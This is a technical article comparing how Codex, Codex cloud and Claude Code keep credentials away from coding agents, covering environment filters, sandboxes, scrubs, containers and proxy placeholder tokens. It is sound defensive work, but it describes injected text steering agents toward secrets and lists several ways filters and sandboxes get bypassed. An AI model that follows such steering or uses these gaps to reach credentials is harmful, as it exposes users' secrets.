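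Whether removing credentials before launch would have kept a secret out of a saved approval depends on how the secret got into the command. If the user typed it into the conversation, it arrived after launch, so there was nothing to strip. If the agent found it in an inherited variable or a `.env` file, removing or blocking it there would have kept it out of the saved rule. But a command that logs in to a database needs a password, so the user might then have supplied it another way. Apiiro's counts don't show how often each case happened.

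Apiiro recommends using environment variables instead of typing secrets into commands. If a command contains a name such as `$DB_PASSWORD`, the harness saves only the name, and the shell fills in the password when the command runs. This keeps the password out of the settings file, but the password must be in the command's environment, and stripping would remove it from there. If it isn't stripped, an agent that prints its environment variables, as NordLayer's did, can still expose it. A placeholder can avoid this conflict because a leaked copy of it is useless.

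METR's harness needed the model key, so stripping could only have hidden it from the agent's commands. That could have made the attacker's request fail if the agent found the key in an environment variable, though METR doesn't say where it was. But the attacker also had SSH access to the machine and might have found the key in the harness's own files. Even without the key, the attacker could have used the open dashboard to run agents at METR's expense. A working login would have prevented both the key's exposure and this misuse, and a spending alert could have shortened the three weeks.

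Users also publish secrets in MCP configuration files, as GitGuardian's survey found. Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* (2026) describes a Hush Security study of about 82,000 such files on GitHub. Of the places where a file called for a credential, 12% contained an actual value. A scanner could not have linked 55% of those values to a provider by their format. Hush didn't try to use any of them, so some may no longer have worked.

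Among the credentials that Hush found, 53% of those whose scope it could determine gave access to a whole organisation, account, workspace or database, and 80% of those with a defined expiry policy didn't expire by default. Hiding these credentials from the agent could stop it from printing them, but wouldn't stop the user from committing a file that contains them.

A user can also create a credential during a session. In a second NordLayer case, a company's MCP connection seemed to prevent an assistant from reading internal documentation. The employee asked whether an API token would give it access instead, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. Removing credentials at launch couldn't have removed a token that didn't exist yet, so preventing this would have depended on the company's rules for who can create tokens and what those tokens can access.

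## How Codex removes secrets by variable name and after setup

The assistant in the NordLayer case could print every environment variable on the computer because its commands had inherited them. In OpenAI's Codex, the `shell_environment_policy` setting controls which variables Codex passes to the commands it runs, and users can change it in `~/.codex/config.toml`. The policy selects variables almost entirely by name, and by default it now removes fewer than it did when OpenAI introduced it. Codex cloud, the version that runs on OpenAI's servers, instead removes secrets after it sets up the project and before the agent starts.

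### Why OpenAI added the policy

OpenAI introduced the policy in May 2025. In OpenAI's *feat*, the note published with the code, the developer explains that Codex had been starting every shell command with a copy of its own environment. If the key Codex uses to call OpenAI's models was in the variable `OPENAI_API_KEY`, every test runner and build script that the agent started received it too. The developer checked the fix by printing this variable from inside Codex's macOS sandbox. The command printed the key before the change and nothing afterwards.

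The harness still had the key, but its subprocesses did not. Like other forms of stripping, this does not protect against a malicious package that the user installs in another terminal.

### The five steps

For each command, Codex builds a new set of variables in this order:

1. `inherit` chooses the starting set. `all` copies Codex's full environment, `core` copies a few basic variables such as `HOME`, `LOGNAME`, `PATH`, `SHELL` and `USER`, and `none` starts with nothing.
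2. The automatic filter removes any variable whose name contains KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, in capitals or lower case. The setting `ignore_default_excludes` turns this filter on or off.
3. `exclude` removes variables whose names match patterns that the user has listed.
4. `set` adds variables with values that the user has written out, replacing any inherited variable of the same name.
5. `include_only`, if the user has filled it in, removes every variable that doesn't match one of its patterns.

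This order comes from a comment in the original code, and OpenAI's later documentation matches it. According to *Advanced Configuration*, the automatic filter runs before the user's own patterns. The newest description is in the English comments of *示例配置*, the Chinese-language edition of OpenAI's sample configuration file, as it stood in September 2026. Those comments put exclusions before the explicit values and the final list.

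The whole procedure fits in one expression. Let B be the names that `inherit` copies, K the names that the automatic filter matches, X the names that the user excludes, S the names that the user sets, and I the names that match `include_only`. The names that reach the command are:

((B − K − X) ∪ S) ∩ I

K is empty if the filter is off, and I covers every possible name if the user has given no list.

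The order matters because `include_only` can't bring back a variable that an earlier step removed. If the filter is on and a user lists `GITHUB_TOKEN` under `include_only`, the token still won't reach the command, because the filter removed it in step 2. The user would have to turn off the filter and rely on the list alone, or supply the token under `set`.

Values under `set` skip the filter and the exclusions, but they still have to pass the final list. An example in *Advanced Configuration* shows how easy this is to miss. It starts from `none`, sets `PATH` and `MY_FLAG`, and then includes only `PATH` and `HOME`. Under the documented order, the command receives only `PATH`, because step 5 removes `MY_FLAG` and `HOME` was never set. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* still stated that explicit values "always win". OpenAI corrected this in the September edition, which warns that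 include filters can remove them.

A user can also use `set` to replace a credential with a less dangerous one. If `DATABASE_URL` normally points to a company's live database, the user can set it to a local test database so that the agent's tests run against it. Putting a real token under `set` is riskier, because the configuration file then contains it in plain text. The Aoki malware that Symantec studied already collects Codex's configuration.

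In these patterns, an asterisk stands for any run of characters and a question mark for exactly one, so `AWS_*` matches every name that begins with `AWS_`. In the September edition, OpenAI also describes a newer format, a table called `filters` that labels each pattern "include" or "exclude". It warns against mixing this table with the older lists in the same configuration layer.

A comment about the filter in the original code mentions only KEY and TOKEN, but the table in the same change adds SECRET. If the comment were right, the filter would not remove a variable called `CLIENT_SECRET`. The table is probably right, because code on Docs.rs, a documentation site for Rust packages, appears to derive from Codex and checks for all three words.

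### How the defaults changed

In the first version, commands received only the core variables, and the name filter was on. The developer warned that the design was "not battle-tested" and would probably need adjusting.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI changed the default starting point from `core` to `all`, the full environment. Bolin (2025) wrote in *feat*, the note on that change, that using `core` as the default had been "too clever". He argued that users could control the environment themselves by choosing which variables to give Codex when they start it. The name filter stayed on. It had previously checked only the handful of variables in `core`, which were unlikely to hold secrets, but now it was the only automatic protection for all the environment variables in the user's terminal.

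It is harder to tell whether the filter is still on by default, partly because the setting is a double negative. With `ignore_default_excludes = false`, Codex does not ignore its default exclusions, so the filter runs. Vaughan (2026) wrote in *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot* in July that Codex applies the filter automatically. OpenAI's sample file from June supports this, since it gives the default as `false`. But the September edition of the file gives the default as `true` and tells users to choose `false` if they want Codex to remove these variables. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* describes the setting without giving a default.

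| Date | Default starting set | Name filter by default |
|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | Full environment | Did not exist |
| May 2025 | `core` | On |
| August 2025 | `all` | On |
| June 2026 (sample file) | `all` | On |
| September 2026 (sample file) | `all` | Off |

The September edition is the newest of these sources and comes from OpenAI, so the filter is probably now off unless the user turns it on. Vaughan's article is older and also disagrees with OpenAI about `core`, listing only `PATH`, `HOME` and `TERM`. The sample files don't show whether OpenAI changed the behaviour over the summer or corrected documentation that was already wrong, so some users may have been without the filter for longer than the table suggests.

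The September sample file adds to the confusion by including the line `ignore_default_excludes = false`, which turns on a filter that is off by default. If a user has never edited the configuration, their commands receive the full environment, including the `OPENAI_API_KEY` variable that led OpenAI to write the policy. Users who want the filter can add the line to their own configuration.

Codex's sandbox reduces the harm from this default. In `workspace-write` mode, which lets commands edit the project, the sandbox blocks network access unless the user turns it on, so a command that reads a token can't send it straight to an attacker. But anything the command prints still goes to the model provider. The user also has to allow network access to download a new package, and if that package is malicious, its install script has access to both the network and the variables.

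### What the name filter catches and misses

Suppose a developer's terminal has the twelve variables below. The third column shows what happens to each when Codex starts from the full environment with the name filter on. The fourth shows the result of adding the exclusions Vaughan recommends, which include `AWS_*`, `GOOGLE_*`, `*PASSWORD*`, `*CREDENTIAL*` and `DATABASE_URL`.

| Variable | What it holds | Name filter | Filter plus Vaughan's list |
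|---|---|---|---|
| `PATH` | Folders to search for programs | Passes | Passes |
| `HOME` | The location of the user's home folder | Passes | Passes |
| `OPENAI_API_KEY` | A key for OpenAI's models | Removed | Removed |
| `AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID` | The identifier of an Amazon cloud key | Removed | Removed |
| `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` | The secret part of that key | Removed | Removed |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | A GitHub login token | Removed | Removed |
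| `DATABASE_URL` | A database address, often with a password in it | Passes | Removed |
| `PGPASSWORD` | A password for a PostgreSQL database | Passes | Removed |
| `GOOGLE_APPLICATION_CREDENTIALS` | The path to a Google Cloud credential file | Passes | Removed |
| `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` | The path to the SSH agent's socket | Passes | Passes |
| `TOKENIZERS_PARALLELISM` | A speed setting for a text-processing library | Removed | Removed |
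| `KEYBOARD_LAYOUT` | The user's keyboard layout | Removed | Removed |

Eight of these variables hold a credential or lead to one, and the name filter removes only four of them. It also removes two harmless variables, because "tokenizers" contains "token" and "keyboard" contains "key". With the filter off, all twelve pass. The list is only an illustration, so it doesn't show what share of credentials the filter would catch on a typical machine.

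`PGPASSWORD` gets through because "password" isn't one of the filter's three words. `DATABASE_URL` is harder to catch because its name describes an address and the password is inside the value. A filter could inspect values as well as names, but it would still miss some passwords, as the secret scanners Apiiro tested did.

The Google and SSH variables contain the paths to a credential file and a socket, not the secrets themselves. Removing the variables stops programs that rely on them, but any program that knows or guesses the paths can still reach the file and the socket. After Codex removes both of Amazon's variables, the agent may still be able to use the account, because Amazon's command-line tool then looks for a login in `~/.aws/credentials`. Preventing that requires hiding the file as well.

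Vaughan's list fixes three of the four misses but still lets `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` through. It also removes some useful settings, such as `AWS_REGION`, which matches `AWS_*`. This variable only sets which data centres Amazon's tools use, and a deployment script may fail without it. Vaughan recommends combining the list with `core`, but `core` should already leave out all eight credential variables, so the exclusions would add little.

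More precise patterns can reduce the false alarms. Assay's *Environment Filtering Reference* describes a tool that cleans the environment before starting programs in a sandbox. Most of its general credential patterns match the end of a name, such as `*_KEY`, `*_TOKEN` and `*_PASSWORD`. They don't match `TOKENIZERS_PARALLELISM` or `KEYBOARD_LAYOUT`, and a pattern for `_CREDENTIAL` catches the Google variable. But the general patterns miss `PGPASSWORD`, which has no underscore before "password", and `AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID`, which ends in "ID". Assay has a separate group of patterns for cloud providers. The reference rates pattern matching as medium security and recommends a stricter mode for untrusted code.

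### Listing what to keep instead

The name filter is a denylist, so it removes variables whose names match the list and lets all others through. An allowlist lets through only the variables it names. In Codex, `core` and `include_only` both work as allowlists, and a user can try a list for a single run by giving it on the command line.

Bernstein, a program that launches coding agents from several companies, applies an allowlist before the agent starts. Every agent gets the same base list of variables, plus a few that depend on the agent. For example, Claude Code gets `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`, and Codex gets `OPENAI_API_KEY` and two settings for OpenAI's service. Bernstein drops everything else unless the user adds it.

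Of the eight credential variables in the example, Bernstein deliberately gives Codex only `OPENAI_API_KEY`. The others would reach Codex only if they were on the base list. Bernstein describes that list as having no API keys, so the main uncertainty is whether it includes `SSH_AUTH_SOCK`, which holds no key and which Git often needs to connect over SSH.

If a company invents a variable called `BILLING_LOGIN`, a denylist lets it through unnoticed, and the user may learn about the gap only after a leak. An allowlist drops the variable, so any command that needs it fails. The user can see that failure and then decide whether the agent should have the login.

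An allowlist annoys users because many programs depend on unusual variables that its author didn't think of. Bolin's remark about `core` suggests that OpenAI ran into this problem. If users respond by passing the full environment everywhere, the allowlist achieves nothing. An allowlist is easier to maintain for a single project, where the same few commands run every day, than for every user of a general tool.

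An allowlist can also let through too much, because, like a denylist, it doesn't check what a value can do. Bernstein gives Aider, another coding agent, keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, although a session may use only one of them. It also gives Google's Gemini the variable that points to a Google Cloud credential file. Depending on the account behind it, that file may give access to much more than a language model.

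Bernstein and Codex's own policy work best together because Bernstein acts before Codex starts and Codex's policy acts when it runs commands. Bernstein can't remove `OPENAI_API_KEY` if Codex needs it to reach its model. Codex can withhold the key from its commands, but under the September defaults it doesn't. A user who launches Codex through Bernstein without changing that default removes most unrelated credentials but still passes the model key to every script the agent runs.

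### What other settings can let through

Codex applies the policy when it starts a subprocess, so a credential can still reach the agent's commands in other ways, such as through the shell's start-up files. A login shell runs these files as if the user had just signed in, and if one of them sets a token, the token returns after the policy has removed it. By default, Codex allows its shell tools to ask for a login shell. In *Advanced Configuration*, OpenAI lists `allow_login_shell = false` as optional extra protection. Moving tokens out of the start-up files also solves the problem and keeps them out of other programs.

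Codex also takes a snapshot of the shell environment by default to speed up repeated commands. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* describes this feature in one line and doesn't mention how it interacts with the policy.

MCP servers have their own settings. For a server on the user's machine, the user can write values directly into the configuration or list the names of variables for Codex to pass on, so one server can get a credential without every command getting it. For a server reached over the web, Codex can log in with a token from a variable such as `GITHUB_TOKEN`. The name filter could then keep the token from the agent's shell commands without breaking the connection. That reduces exposure, but the agent can still misuse the token's authority by calling the server's tools, as in the GitHub case that Ganesan describes.

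A project can change the policy too. Codex reads a configuration file from the project's folder if the user has marked the project as trusted. OpenAI bars these files from changing certain settings, such as the model provider and its address, but the list in *Advanced Configuration* doesn't include `shell_environment_policy`. A project could therefore turn off a filter that the user had turned on. Projects have good reasons to choose their variables, since their tests may need particular ones, but users should check the file for `shell_environment_policy` before they trust a repository.

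By default, Codex saves its own login credentials in a file called `auth.json` in its settings folder, although users can choose the operating system's keychain instead. Removing `OPENAI_API_KEY` from a command's environment doesn't hide that file. Companies that connect Codex to models through their own service can have Codex run a separate program to fetch a token when it needs one, so the token doesn't have to be in a variable that commands could inherit. Codex refreshes the token every five minutes by default.

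### Removing secrets after setup in Codex cloud

Codex cloud runs each task in a container on OpenAI's servers, so the agent has no access to the user's computer. The SSH keys, login files and environment variables on that computer therefore don't need to be removed. The agent can find only what the user has put in the project or configured for the cloud environment.

Some projects still need a credential to get started, for example to download a company's private packages. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex cloud first runs a setup phase with network access and any secrets the user has configured. It then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which works offline unless the user has turned on internet access for that environment.

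This avoids the guesswork of the name filter. If a user has configured `DATABASE_URL` as a secret, Codex removes it even though its name contains none of the filter's three words. The user has to decide what counts as a secret, but will probably make fewer mistakes than the filter. If a secret exists only in the environment, the two-phase design should prevent leaks as effectively as the removal in Goel's experiment did.

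Setup can also copy a secret into a file, and removing the original doesn't remove the copy. A script might write an npm token to the npm configuration file to download private packages. If it clones a repository using an address that contains a token, Git saves that address in the project's `.git/config` file. A build can put a password into the program it produces. GitGuardian found many such copies on the machines hit by Shai-Hulud. Most of those machines were build servers, which do much the same work as a setup phase.

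OpenAI describes removing the secrets that the user configured, but does not promise to search for copies. The person who writes the setup script is best placed to prevent copies. The script can pass the token directly to the command that needs it, or delete the configuration file once the packages have downloaded. A token that can only download packages and expires soon after setup would do little harm if the script missed a copy.

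Keeping the agent offline limits the damage from a leftover copy of a secret, because the agent's commands can't send it to an attacker's server. The agent could still print the secret in the conversation or include it in its code changes. If the user publishes those changes without noticing the secret, it becomes public. Turning on internet access removes much of this protection, so it makes sense to check for leftover files first.

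The setup phase is also vulnerable because it runs other people's code while the secrets are present. A malicious package's install script, like the one in Nx, can read the configured secrets from its environment and may be able to send them over the network. Removing the secrets before the agent starts would not prevent this. A project can reduce the risk by installing only package versions it has already checked and by running install scripts in a separate step without secrets.

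Removing secrets after setup also doesn't suit a task that needs one while the agent is working. For example, an agent can't run tests against a password-protected database if the password was removed before the agent started. The user could put a test database inside the container, with a password that works nowhere else. If the tests need the real database, the user has to give the agent some form of access to it, and if the password is supplied as an ordinary variable, every command that inherits the variable can read it.

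## How Claude Code hides login files and variables from shell commands

Claude Code's sandbox can block shell commands from reading chosen files and remove chosen environment variables. It can therefore hide an AWS key that is stored both in a variable and in `~/.aws/credentials`. Codex can remove the variable, but a command may still read the key from the file. Users have to turn on Claude Code's sandbox and name each credential they want to hide. The agent's other tools need separate rules because the sandbox covers only shell commands.

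### What the sandbox leaves readable

According to Anthropic, the sandbox is off until the user types `/sandbox` in a session or enables it in a settings file. On macOS it uses the Seatbelt security framework, and on Linux and WSL2 (the Linux environment for Windows) it uses a program called bubblewrap. Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox on Windows itself and, by default, on any system where a required program is missing. A user who copies their settings to a new Linux machine could therefore lose the protection until they install bubblewrap. The setting `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit instead of running without the sandbox.

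The sandbox restricts writing and network access much more than reading. Commands normally need approval to connect to a new site, but by default they can read SSH keys and cloud logins. The sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to block, so it hides only what the user lists.

The network limit makes a stolen key harder to send out, but the key may still leave through a site the user has approved. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can let data out, and the Nx malware uploaded its victims' secrets to GitHub.

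Some credentials aren't in files or variables. On Linux, an optional component lets the sandbox block sockets such as the SSH agent's. All sandbox traffic passes through a network proxy, which blocks any hostname that resolves only to a local address. The proxy treats the cloud metadata address as local, but a direct connection to its numeric address needs the same approval as any other connection.

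### Deny entries

Users list credentials under the `sandbox.credentials` setting. Each entry gives a file path or a variable name, and a mode. In `deny` mode, the operating system stops sandboxed commands from reading a listed file, and Claude Code removes a listed variable before each sandboxed command runs. The other mode, `mask`, gives commands a placeholder instead. Anthropic's example denies the SSH folder, the AWS credentials file, `GITHUB_TOKEN` and `NPM_TOKEN`.

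Unlike Codex's filter, deny entries don't depend on guesses about names, because each entry names one credential. But the user has to think of every credential and every copy of it.

Claude Code can load settings from several files. One belongs to the user and applies in every project, one is shared by everyone on a project, one is for the user in that project only, and an organisation can deploy its own. Claude Code combines the deny entries from all the files that a session loads. If D₁ to Dₙ are the sets of entries in those files, it hides

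D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ … ∪ Dₙ

A settings file can add entries but can't remove those added by another file. If the user's file denies `~/.ssh`, the project's denies `NPM_TOKEN` and the company's denies `~/.aws/credentials`, the agent's sandboxed commands can't read any of them. If one file masks a variable and another denies it, the variable is denied.

A careless or hostile project can't remove a Claude Code user's deny entries, whereas in Codex a trusted project's configuration may be able to turn off a filter that the user turned on. A project may still be able to exempt some commands from the Claude Code entries, because its settings can list commands to run outside the sandbox. An organisation can make Claude Code ignore such lists by turning off unsandboxed retries in its managed settings.

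Deny entries for files also depend on the part of the sandbox that controls file access. If a user turns that part off and keeps only the network limits, the entries for files stop working, but the entries for variables still apply. A project can't turn that part off, and if an organisation's managed settings deny a credential file, only those settings can.

Claude Code's general file rules are less strict. An `allowRead` entry can reopen part of a folder that another rule blocks, and Claude Code merges these entries too. A developer can therefore widen the access an organisation's file policy allows, unless the organisation locks the policy.

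Users who don't want to list every file can turn on `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`. This stops sandboxed commands from reading the home folder and other places that hold the user's files, apart from the working folders and a few exceptions. It works like an allowlist, so it can hide a copy of a key that the user has forgotten about, but it doesn't hide a `.env` file in the project.

The sandbox also stops commands from changing Claude Code's settings files. Otherwise, a command could grant itself more access or add a hook, which is a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a set point in a session. Sandboxed commands can't change the file that stores Claude Code's login either, but they can read it unless the user adds a deny entry for it.

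### Commands that leave the sandbox

Deny entries don't apply to commands that run outside the sandbox. When the sandbox causes a command to fail, Claude may ask to run it again without the sandbox. In the manual permission mode, the user sees a prompt unless a saved rule already allows the command. An old "don't ask again" answer can therefore let a command run with the user's full access. Users can turn off these retries by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false`.

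Users can also choose commands that always run outside the sandbox. They might do this for Git, because its SSH connections can fail inside the sandbox. On Linux, Git can connect if the user has allowed the server and Git can read the key file, but a deny entry for `~/.ssh` can break the connection. Anthropic reports that on macOS the connection fails even without a deny entry.

One solution is to connect over HTTPS, but this usually requires an access token, which is another credential to protect. The other is to let Git's network commands run outside the sandbox, where they can read the SSH key again. This removes the protection for those commands, but it is better than turning off the sandbox for everything. An exception for `git push` alone also exposes much less than one for every Docker command.

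### Removing variables from all subprocesses

Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` to 1 strips credentials from the environments of shell commands, hooks and MCP servers that Claude Code starts on the user's machine, according to Anthropic's variable reference as of November 2026. This covers more programs than deny entries do, but it affects only environment variables. It works whether or not the sandbox is on.

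The scrub recognises a credential by the variable's name or its value, whereas Codex's filter checks only names. The scrub could therefore catch a known type of token in a variable called `BILLING_LOGIN`. Like a secret scanner, it may still miss a password that looks like an ordinary word.

The scrub leaves GitHub tokens and proxy settings in place, probably because many commands need them. The GitHub exception is serious, given how attackers used the GitHub tokens stolen through Nx. A company's proxy address may also include a username and password.

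A deny entry for `GITHUB_TOKEN` removes it from sandboxed commands but not from hooks or MCP servers. Anthropic's *Environment variables* explains that a settings file can't remove a variable but can set it to an empty value, which subprocesses inherit. Claude Code gets the empty value too, so this doesn't suit a key it needs. If nothing in the session needs the token, the simplest solution is to unset it in the terminal before starting Claude Code.

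A token can also reappear after Claude Code has removed it. If a user names a script in `CLAUDE_ENV_FILE`, Claude Code runs it before each shell command, and the command can read any variable the script exports. Shell start-up files cause a similar problem in Codex.

Claude Code's GitHub Action, which runs the agent in GitHub workflows, turns on the scrub automatically when a project lets people without write access use the Action. This is a sensible default because a stranger's text could steer the agent towards the workflow's secrets. But the scrub wouldn't remove a GitHub token like the one in the Nx workflow, so the project still has to limit what that token can do.

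When the scrub is on, Claude Code also ignores any setting that would turn off the sandbox's file controls, so deny entries for files keep working while the sandbox is on. The scrub also lets users limit how many times the agent may call a particular script in a session, for example by capping `deploy.sh` at two calls. This limits misuse of the script, since a deployment script can do harm without revealing its credentials. Anthropic describes the cap as an extra layer of defence because it checks the text of each command and can miss repeated calls made while a command runs.

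### Coverage by type of tool

Claude Code's built-in file tools, such as Read and Edit, run outside the sandbox. If a user denies `~/.aws/credentials` only in the sandbox settings, a shell command can't open the file but the Read tool still can. To block the Read tool, the user needs a permission rule, which Claude Code checks before it runs a tool.

Anthropic explains that Claude Code also adds the user's Read deny rules to the sandbox's configuration, so for files, a Read deny rule covers more than a deny entry in the sandbox settings. The two use different path formats. A path that starts with one slash is absolute in the sandbox settings but relative to the project in a Read deny rule, where an absolute path needs two slashes. Copying a path from one to the other can leave the intended file unprotected.

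| Control | Sandboxed commands | Unsandboxed commands | Built-in file tools | Hooks and local MCP servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny entry for a file | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deny entry for a variable | Yes | No | Not applicable | No |
| Read deny rule | Yes | Not enforced by the operating system | Yes | No |
| Subprocess scrub | Variables only | Variables only | Not applicable | Variables only |
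| Container or virtual machine around Claude Code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row applies to credentials that the user leaves outside the container or virtual machine.

Hooks and local MCP servers are the least restricted, because they run with the user's full access. The scrub can remove credentials from their variables, but none of the first four controls limits which files they open. A permission rule can stop Claude from calling an MCP server's tools, but it doesn't restrict the server itself.

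The operating system enforces the sandbox's rules, so they hold even if a command does something unexpected. Claude Code itself enforces the rules for its file tools, so those rules are what Ganesan calls in-agent controls. A bug in Claude Code could therefore let the Read tool open a file that the sandbox would have blocked.

### Choosing what to hide

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists 30 decisions that a harness builder has to make, with a test for each. The list comes mostly from Joshi's work on Crewroom, a private desktop harness. One decision is which credentials to hide, which depends on the difference between secrets known by place and secrets known by name.

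SSH keys, cloud logins and tokens for publishing packages are usually in fixed places, so a harness can hide them by location. Few projects need to read these places directly. The harness has to identify other files by name alone, such as `.env` files and files with "key" in their names. These are often ordinary parts of a project, and hiding them can stop the project's tests from running.

Joshi compares several policies. Hiding everything on one list gives strong protection but breaks projects. A harness can instead hide the fixed login locations every time and apply name-based rules only where they don't disrupt existing work, but this leaves some secrets readable. It can also let the user decide what goes on the list, which Joshi considers flexible but weak.

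Claude Code's deny entries are of this last kind. Joshi's criticism is fair for someone who never adds an entry, since an empty list protects nothing. A company that deploys a good list to all its developers gets something closer to the second policy.

Joshi proposes that the fixed locations where logins are stored must always stay hidden from shell commands and every built-in file tool, in every permission mode. A Claude Code deny entry alone doesn't meet this standard because it doesn't block the Read tool. A user can get much closer by adding a Read deny rule and turning off unsandboxed retries, as long as no excluded command can read the file.

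Hiding too many files can block ordinary work, as Joshi found after changing a harness to hide credential files by both location and name. The change passed a security review, but in a later test of ordinary tasks, an agent working in a subfolder couldn't read the `.env` file in the repository's main folder. An agent in a second working copy of a repository couldn't open a package registry settings file that was part of the project. Projects inside hidden or synchronised folders lost access to their own `.env` files.

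The security review had missed these problems because it measured only what the change blocked. Joshi therefore recommends running the same set of ordinary tasks after every security change and comparing the harness's decisions with its earlier ones. This also helps security, because users who can't get their work done are likely to turn the protection off.

### Testing whether a credential is hidden

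Joshi also recommends a canary test for environment variables. The tester creates a fake variable for each kind of name the harness is supposed to remove, then checks that a command can't read any of them. For files, the tester requests a hidden file through every tool that accepts a path. The tool should deny the request or prompt the user first. Joshi also tests at least 50 variations of hidden filenames, since a rule may cover a key file but miss a backup copy.

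A Claude Code user could check the scrub with a small version of the canary test, by setting fake credentials in the terminal and asking Claude to list the variables that a command receives. The fake values should have the same format as real ones, because the scrub can detect a credential by its value and might miss a fake one even if it would remove the real one. Claude has to run the command, because commands that the user types at Claude Code's own shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox.

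Crewroom failed Joshi's own test for hiding credentials. Of the 30 items on the checklist, it passed 11 and failed 14, and Joshi didn't test the other five. Joshi publishes only the verdict for the credential item, so readers can't tell which tool or file caused the failure or how serious it was. One counterexample was enough to fail an item, and in the notes Joshi rates the credential item more favourably under a narrower reading of the checklist.

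Joshi built the harness, wrote the checklist and did the scoring, and nobody else checked the work. Most of the test scenarios ran only once, with scripted replies in place of a real model. Builders have more reason to overlook failures than to invent them, so this failure is easier to believe than a pass would have been. It suggests that a builder can know the rule and still miss a case, but one private harness can't show how common the problem is.

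### Enclosing the whole harness

Sandboxing each command does not cover the harness or its file tools, hooks and local MCP servers. To cover them all, Anthropic recommends running Claude Code in a container, in a virtual machine or under Anthropic's sandbox runtime, the package underlying the command sandbox. Every program that the harness starts then runs inside the same boundary.

If a user runs Claude Code in a container that holds only the project, shell commands, the Read tool and hooks can't reach the user's SSH folder. They also can't reach forgotten copies of a key elsewhere on the computer, so the user doesn't need to list files to hide. A command retried without the sandbox still runs inside the container.

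Joshi calls a container or virtual machine the strongest option, but one that takes more work because it creates a separate environment to maintain. A sandbox around each command has less overhead, adding tens of milliseconds per command in Joshi's harness. It is harder to get right because its rules apply to paths, not files, so protecting a key requires blocking commands from moving or renaming it as well as reading it. Joshi adds that only a separate machine protects credentials from other code running under the user's account.

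The container protects only the credentials the user leaves outside it. If the user shares their home folder with the container, or passes in every variable from the terminal, the agent can read the credentials they contain. Sharing a project also shares its `.env` file. An agent with access to the socket that controls Docker, the software that runs the containers, effectively has access to the host machine.

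The harness also needs a credential for its model. If the user stores this credential in a file inside the container, the agent's tools may be able to read it. Docker's *Authenticate cloud agents* recommends setting up the login in a separate secret store before starting the agent, so that the login doesn't depend on files inside the sandbox.

Users can run the command sandbox inside a container to hide the remaining credentials from shell commands. In some containers, bubblewrap works only in a weaker mode that lets commands see information about other processes. Anthropic advises using this mode only when the container already provides enough protection.

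### Variables in Claude's cloud environments

Claude Code can also run on Anthropic's servers, where each session gets a new virtual machine and a copy of the project's repository. The user's login files and variables stay on their computer, as they do with Codex cloud. Unlike Codex cloud, Claude's service doesn't remove user-configured credentials before the agent starts.

Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* stated in July 2026 that Claude's cloud environments had no dedicated secrets store. When a session starts, the service copies the configured values into ordinary environment variables, which any command can read. Anyone who uses the environment can also read them, and an organisation can share an environment with all its members. Anthropic therefore tells users not to put API keys or other credentials there.

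Setup scripts don't solve the problem, because everyone who uses the environment can read the script, including any token written into it. After the script runs, the service saves the contents of the disk and reuses them in later sessions for about seven days. If the script writes a token to a configuration file, every session that starts from that saved copy could contain the token.

By default, a credential can also leak through more network routes in Claude's cloud sessions than in Codex cloud, where the agent normally works offline. Claude's sessions can reach package registries, GitHub and major cloud services unless the user chooses a stricter setting. Logins that need a browser, such as Amazon's single sign-on, don't work in these sessions, so a user who needs Amazon's cloud may be tempted to add a long-lived key, the kind of credential that does the most harm if it leaks.

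For GitHub, a proxy outside the virtual machine holds the user's real token, so the agent can use GitHub without seeing it. But Anthropic explains that if the user sets `GITHUB_TOKEN` in the environment, the service passes the token in unchanged, and every command can read it.

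## Placeholder credentials that a proxy swaps for real ones

The GitHub proxy in Claude's cloud sessions lets an agent use a token that it can't read. On a user's own computer, Claude Code's `mask` mode does much the same for credentials the user chooses. A mask entry gives sandboxed commands a worthless placeholder, whereas a deny entry hides the credential completely. A proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real credential when a request leaves for an approved host. Anthropic suggests this arrangement for deployments that need extra protection, because the credential stays safe even if something goes wrong in the agent's environment.

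### One GitHub request under mask mode

Suppose a developer on Linux keeps a GitHub token in the variable `GH_TOKEN`. In their own settings file, they mask the variable and list `api.github.com` under `injectHosts`, which names the hosts that may receive the real token. They also allow sandboxed commands to connect to `api.github.com` and `registry.npmjs.org`, and they let the proxy decrypt requests. When they ask Claude to list the open issues in a private repository, this happens:

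1. Claude Code starts a sandboxed `curl` command. Its `GH_TOKEN` variable contains a placeholder, which Anthropic calls a sentinel.
2. `curl` puts the placeholder in the request's login header and connects through the sandbox proxy, because it has no direct route to the network.
3. The proxy checks that `api.github.com` is an allowed host.
4. The proxy decrypts the request, finds the placeholder and checks that this host may receive the token.
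5. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token, encrypts the request again and forwards it.
6. GitHub accepts the token and returns the issues.

If the command prints its environment variables, only the placeholder reaches the conversation, the model provider's servers and any saved transcript. The assistant in the NordLayer case would have printed placeholders for any variables its user had masked. Claude Code creates a new placeholder for each session, so one from an earlier session should be useless even on the same computer.

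### The same token in three unwanted requests

An agent that has read hostile text, or simply made a mistake, might send the same placeholder elsewhere or use it for something the user didn't ask for. With the same settings, the proxy handles four possible requests as follows:

| Request | Host allowed? | Host approved for this token? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| List issues through `api.github.com` | Yes | Yes | GitHub receives the real token and returns the issues |
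| Send the token to an unknown site | No | No | The proxy holds or refuses the connection |
| Send the token to `registry.npmjs.org` | Yes | No | npm receives the placeholder |
| Publish private code through `api.github.com` | Yes | Yes | GitHub receives the real token and publishes the code |

When a command tries to reach an unknown site, Claude Code's manual mode prompts the user to approve the connection. If the user approves it by mistake, the token is still safe because the site isn't on the token's own list of allowed sites. That protection doesn't cover the project's code, which the command could send to the site. According to Anthropic, turning on `strictAllowlist` makes the proxy block unknown sites without prompting.

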